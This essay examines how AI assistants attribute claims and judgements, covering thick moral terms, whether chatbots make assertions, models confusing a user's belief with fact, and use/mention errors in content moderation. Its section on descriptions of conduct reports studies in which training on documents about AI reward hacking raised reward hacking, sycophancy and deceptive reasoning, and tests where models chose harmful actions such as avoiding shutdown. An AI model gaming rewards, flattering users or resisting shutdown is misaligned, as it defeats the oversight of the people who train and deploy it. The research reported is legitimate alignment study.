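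A perfect predictor of opinion in a slaveholding society would have predicted that most citizens saw nothing wrong with slavery. A realist can conclude that the citizens were mistaken. An anti-realist can also condemn slavery, without believing that the citizens missed a moral fact. Someone who thinks that a community's attitudes make things right or wrong will treat the prediction as evidence of what was right in that society, much as a linguist treats speakers' judgements as evidence of what is grammatical in their dialect. All three can agree that the prediction is accurate, and it gives them no reason to change their view of what morality is.

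Talat and colleagues also object that conflicting verdicts can't form a consistent ethics. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers normally start from intuitions that conflict, then revise both the intuitions and their general principles until the two fit together. This is a good defence of collecting the verdicts, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in this way, so people would still have to decide which of the crowd's verdicts to give up. LawZero's plan to ask what a given moral principle implies has a similar limit, since someone has to choose the principle.

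## When an output describes and when it endorses

Delphi's verdict "It's wrong" leaves out whose judgement it is, and ordinary assistants often write sentences that leave this out too. Suppose a hospital starts discharging patients with liver disease a day early to free beds. The policy does free beds, but the share of these patients readmitted within a month rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and the managers drop the policy after a year. Someone asks an assistant about it, and the reply includes the sentence "The policy was a reckless failure."

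### Four readings of one sentence

A reader can take this sentence in four ways, and each has its own way of being wrong.

| Reading | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|
| A statement about the policy | Readmissions rose just as much at hospitals without the policy, or the managers had weighed the risk carefully |
| A report of what people say | Hardly anyone described the policy like that, whatever it did to patients |
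| A line in a character's voice | The character would not say it |
| The assistant's own assertion | The statement is false, or the assistant had no good grounds for it |

The first two readings are p and *someone says that p*. The nurses' union might call the policy reckless in every newspaper, while an audit finds that the hospital was simply admitting sicker patients that year. A report that the union calls the policy reckless would still be accurate. If the sentence comes from a speech that the user requested for a politician in a play, the audit doesn't make the speech any worse.

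A statement becomes an assertion when someone puts it forward as true, and that person should then give the listener some grounds for it. An inquiry into a hospital policy might list "the policy was a reckless failure" as a hypothesis to investigate. This is a statement about the policy, but nobody has asserted it yet. If an assistant asserts it with no information about the hospital, the assistant is at fault even if it turns out to be true, just as a doctor would be for guessing a diagnosis without opening the patient's chart.

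The words are the same in all four cases, but the request often shows which reading is right. The sentence might follow "How did the policy turn out?", "Summarise the union's statement" or "Write the opposition leader's speech". "Tell me about the early-discharge policy" is less clear, because the model might be condensing newspaper comment while the user takes the result as the assistant's own verdict. If the user then pastes the reply into an email, the recipient can't see the request.

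A model can also drop an attribution that appears in the document it is working from. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of models answering questions about documents for journalists, found that concerns quoted from a source in a news article became the model's own assertions. Some answers hedged with phrases like "is seen as", but didn't specify who saw it that way. The study describes this as a bigger problem for reporters than invented facts, because they can't judge whether to trust a source they can't identify.

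Phrases such as "I think" don't help much in telling whether an output endorses a claim or describes someone else's view. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) defines a reply's attribution rate as the share of its first-person and third-party markers that are first-person. A reply with three uses of "I think" and one of "experts argue" scores 0.75. The study gives this metric the least weight because a model can easily add "I think". For example, "I think the policy was a reckless failure" could be a newspaper's opinion with "I think" added.

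### A word that describes and condemns

Even as a plain statement about the policy, the sentence is hard to check because "reckless" both describes the managers as having taken a serious risk and condemns them for it. Philosophers call words like "reckless", "cruel" and "brave" thick, in contrast to thin words like "good" and "wrong", which evaluate something without describing it in much detail.

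Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), doubted that anyone could separate a thick word's description from its evaluation. He argued that an outsider can't predict where a community will apply the word next without grasping the point of the evaluation, though the outsider needn't share it. Suppose somebody defines recklessness as taking a more than 10 per cent risk of serious harm. That definition would cover a surgeon whose operation kills 30 per cent of patients, even if they would all die without it and the surgeon therefore isn't reckless. It could also miss a driver who recklessly reads messages at high speed, because most such journeys end safely. Reckless acts share a risk that wasn't worth taking, and judging that is itself an evaluation. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, also relies on an evaluation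 when it defines recklessness in terms of a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk.

Hilary Putnam made a related argument about the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian can write that a ruler was cruel and that this provoked rebellions. Calling him cruel helps explain the rebellions, as a description would, but it also condemns him. Putnam concluded that such words are neither purely factual nor purely evaluative.

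R. M. Hare held the opposite view, that a thick word combines a description with a separate evaluation. Someone with different values could then accept the description but choose another word, as an investor might call the same managers bold. One objection is that nobody has managed to write out the neutral description. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka answered in 2009 that the description can be incomplete. On an analysis like theirs, "reckless" might mean "wrong because of something about how the person dealt with risk", without the definition specifying what that something is. People then need a view about which ways of dealing with risk are wrong before they can apply the word to a new case. This explains the outsider's difficulty, even though the only evaluation in the definition is the thin word "wrong".

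Elstein and Hurka's reply seems to work as an account of what the word means, but it gives a fact-checker nothing to look up. Whichever side is right, a reader can check how large the risk was, whether the managers had been warned and what else they could have done, but then has to judge whether the extra beds justified the risk. "Failure" has a similar problem, since the policy did free the beds.

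### Whether an assistant asserts anything

Reading the sentence as the assistant's own assertion assumes that an assistant can assert things. In a 2023 paper with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, Shanahan proposed treating whatever a chatbot produces as role play, in which the model plays a part, usually a helpful assistant, without having settled on one version of it. The paper uses the example of twenty questions, a game in which a person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may not have picked an object, so regenerating its final answer may produce a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

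On this account, the assistant is a character, and only the character thinks that the policy was reckless. The paper still distinguishes several kinds of false output. The model may make something up, or it may play a character who deceives. It may also play an honest assistant with outdated information, as when a model trained before the end of 2022 names France as the current football world champions. Generating the answer several times can help distinguish made-up answers from outdated ones, because made-up answers are more likely to change.

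If a language model's outputs are role play, the people who set up the role are responsible for false outputs. They include the developer who trained the model to play the role, the company that offered it to the public and sometimes the user who wrote the character. A hospital could not defend its chatbot's advice by saying that the chatbot was playing a character, because the patient who followed the advice really took the wrong dose.

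Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that current models don't make assertions. To assert, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it talks to must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because it only continues text. Later training for correctness may give an assistant's outputs a descriptive function, but the assistant still fails the second requirement. Users may stop trusting a chatbot that misleads them, and its developers may then retrain it, but the loss falls on the company, and it is hard to see how it penalizes the model. Butlin and Viebahn also consider cases where a person uses an AI system to assert something on their behalf, much as a company uses a spokesperson. That person or company would then answer for the system's output.

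Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think there are serious arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. One argument for it is that chatbots answer questions and people rely on the answers. They suggest a middle category, proto-assertion, based on how children learn to assert things. Parents are responsible for much of what a small child says, so this view would probably also leave most of the responsibility for a chatbot's answers with people. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic agents with beliefs and intentions. If they are right, an assistant could itself be at fault for a false assertion, although somebody else would still have to pay for the damage.

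Courts can assign responsibility without settling this dispute. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not intent to deceive, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can intend or believe anything.

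### What a user believes and what is true

When models read a user's message, they also have to distinguish what the user believes from what is true. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on this in 2025. Dolan (2025) describes the design in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. The researchers built 13,000 questions from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects. Half the sentences were factual, and half had been altered to make them false. One type of question states "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

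When asked what a user believed, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time if the belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent of the time if it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Ignorance of the facts can't explain this, because the newer models were right about 91 per cent of the time when asked whether statements were true, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who says they believe people use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asks what percentage they believe it is. ChatGPT replies that the figure is a myth, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

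The question is a little strange, because someone who states a belief and immediately asks "Do I believe that?" might be wondering whether they should believe it. This could excuse some wrong answers, but the question is just as strange when the belief is true, and the models handled that version well.

The same models did much better when the belief was somebody else's. The newer models recognised false beliefs 95 per cent of the time with "Mary believes that X", compared with 62.6 per cent with "I believe that X". So they can separate whether someone believes a claim from whether it is true. The difference is probably because post-training teaches assistants to correct the user's mistakes, and Mary isn't the user. Nobody can know something false, but the models rarely pointed out the contradiction when a prompt included a claim that somebody did.

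All these models have since been superseded. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the first-person question with 18 ways of expressing a belief and ten open-weight models, including several from the Qwen 3.5 family. They measured how much more accurate each model was when X was true than when it was false. The average difference was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", it was −14, so the models did better when X was false.

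The reversal for doubt is what one would expect from a model that answers a question about X instead of one about the user, since it would reject doubts about true statements and accept doubts about false ones. The figure for "I vaguely remember" is less convincing because people can't strictly remember something that never happened, so a model that answers "no" may only be applying the strict meaning of "remember". That explanation doesn't work for "I am certain", because people can be certain of things that are false.

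Nguyen and Salim also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. On false claims, models were right 25.1 per cent of the time when they used their reasoning mainly to check the claim and 75.8 per cent of the time when they used it for something else. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about false claims.

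| Wording of the belief | No instruction | Checking required | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Adding one instruction removed most of the errors for the ordinary belief words, so the models could mostly do the task but had been answering the wrong question. About a fifth of the answers were still wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may do better.

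This fault is close to the opposite of sycophancy, in which an assistant treats the user's belief in p as a reason to assert p. The models in these tests treated the falsity of p as a reason to deny that the user believes it. Both mistakes confuse whether p is true with whether the user believes it, and training an assistant to challenge its users could make the second mistake worse.

### Quoting harmful words

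Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the phrase, while someone who writes "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate" only mentions it. A filter that doesn't separate use from mention will remove corrections as well as the false claims they correct.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can tell use from mention. Each test pair had a post containing hate speech or misinformation and a reply that repeated some of its words in order to reject it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 made this mistake in only 8 per cent of the replies to misinformation, but it also classed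 half of the actual misinformation as mention, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms when it had to decide only whether a post was harmful, flagging 9 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 10 per cent of the replies to misinformation. It flagged replies to misinformation more often if they contained quotation marks (25 per cent, against 10 per cent without them), which is surprising because quotation marks normally show that a writer is repeating someone else's words. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the language is more severe, so the quotation marks themselves may not be the cause.

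Explaining the distinction in the prompt, with some examples and a request to reason step by step, reduced the false alarms to under 2 per cent for hate speech and about 4 per cent for misinformation. The share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught fell only slightly, from 80 to 77.6 per cent.

These models are old, and the newest results concern much smaller systems. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on messages in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One test masked a slur against women in 144 messages, half of which used the slur and half of which condemned its use. The best classifier flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 abusive messages. Its mistakes were the reverse of GPT-4's, and moderators would probably consider them more dangerous.

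### Descriptions of conduct that models adopt

A model trained on text that only describes a behaviour can start to behave that way. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study that Anthropic published in 2025. They looked at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score while violating the intent of a request. They used a language model to help write two sets of fictional documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Both sets discussed the behaviour in general terms without demonstrating it.

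In one of their most capable models, further training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5 per cent. In a model from Anthropic's Haiku line, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. One of the other models showed no increase after the first set. The effect also spread to related behaviour, as Haiku became more likely to tell users with stated political views what they would want to hear.

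Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through several kinds of realistic post-training. The training removed the increase in the most harmful behaviour, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning (from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent) under one method. Slight increases in reward hacking remained after every method, though some of these may be noise. Companies normally apply several methods in sequence, which would probably remove more of the effect.

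Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the question by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. The models then answered questions in which an AI assistant has to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in only one of the two sets of questions. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

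| Text about AI in the training data | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1 per cent added, with AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1 per cent added, with AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they didn't mention, while the small effect of the documents about bad behaviour did not carry over.

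All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Post-training therefore removed the harm from the added descriptions of misconduct but left much of the benefit from the good examples.

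If many documents report that AI assistants act in a certain way, a model that predicts text well will predict that the next AI assistant acts that way too. When a developer uses that model to produce an assistant's words, the assistant acts as the model predicts. This can happen even when nothing has gone wrong in next-token training.

But the documents in Tice and colleagues' study gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative as well as describing what it did, so the good examples may have worked partly as arguments for good behaviour. Testing the effect of description alone would require documents that report the same conduct with approval, with disapproval and without comment. Other limits are that the models were small, the questions had only two answers, and the team had the resources for only one training run of each version.

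LawZero cites Anthropic's finding as a reason to record such texts only as things that somebody wrote, so that its Predictor would have no incentive to imitate them. This idea is still untested.

### Asking for the parts separately

A user can avoid some of this confusion by dividing up the question. "Was the early-discharge policy a reckless failure?" invites a one-sentence verdict that could have any of the four readings. The user could instead ask:

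> 1. How did readmissions and deaths among liver patients change after the hospital began discharging them early, compared with similar hospitals that didn't?
> 2. Who has called the policy reckless or a failure, where did they say so, and who disagrees?
> 3. How likely is it that the policy itself raised the share of patients readmitted within a month by at least five percentage points?
> 4. What evidence would settle that, and has anyone collected it?

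The first question is about the claim, the second about who holds it, the third about its probability and the fourth about what would settle the matter. The third specifies an effect because the probability that the policy was "reckless" would depend on what the word means as well as on what happened. Suppose the assistant replies that readmissions doubled, that the union called the policy reckless and the managers disagreed, and that the probability of the specified effect is 75 per cent. If an audit then finds that the hospital had been admitting sicker patients, the 75 per cent should fall, but the answer about the union is still correct. The user can also ask what the managers knew and what alternatives they had, then decide whether "reckless" is fair.

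This rewriting doesn't guarantee correct answers. The assistant may invent a source or attribute a claim to the wrong person, so the user has to look up the union's statement. The 75 per cent is also generated text, and the user can judge whether to trust it only from a record of similar forecasts and their outcomes. A model may also mix up questions that were asked separately, since Nguyen and Salim's models still made many mistakes when told exactly what not to do. Nguyen and Salim also warn that forbidding fact-checking could suppress corrections that a user needs.

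Attributing a claim to a source can change how a model uses it as evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared evidence stated directly with the same evidence introduced by "someone said that". In all seven set-ups tested, the second wording made models more likely to move their probabilities in the opposite direction to the evidence. Some caution about hearsay is sensible, but a report from an unknown person should normally make the claim slightly more likely. The study suggests that the models may have learned from conversation that people who add "someone said" often doubt what follows. The models may also have been reasoning about why somebody said it. A user who wants the evidence weighed properly should therefore name the source and describe its track record.

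The separate answers may also merge again when software condenses a conversation for later use. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether information about who made a claim, and how certain it was, survives this. It survived 14.4 per cent of the time when it was part of the prose and 30.3 per cent when it had its own field, so most of it was lost either way. The field also worked badly for disputed claims. In one example, a sales team names the Helsinki office as responsible for a client and the account plan names Berlin, but the form has room for only one source. A user who saves the answers about the hospital should give the union and the managers a line each.
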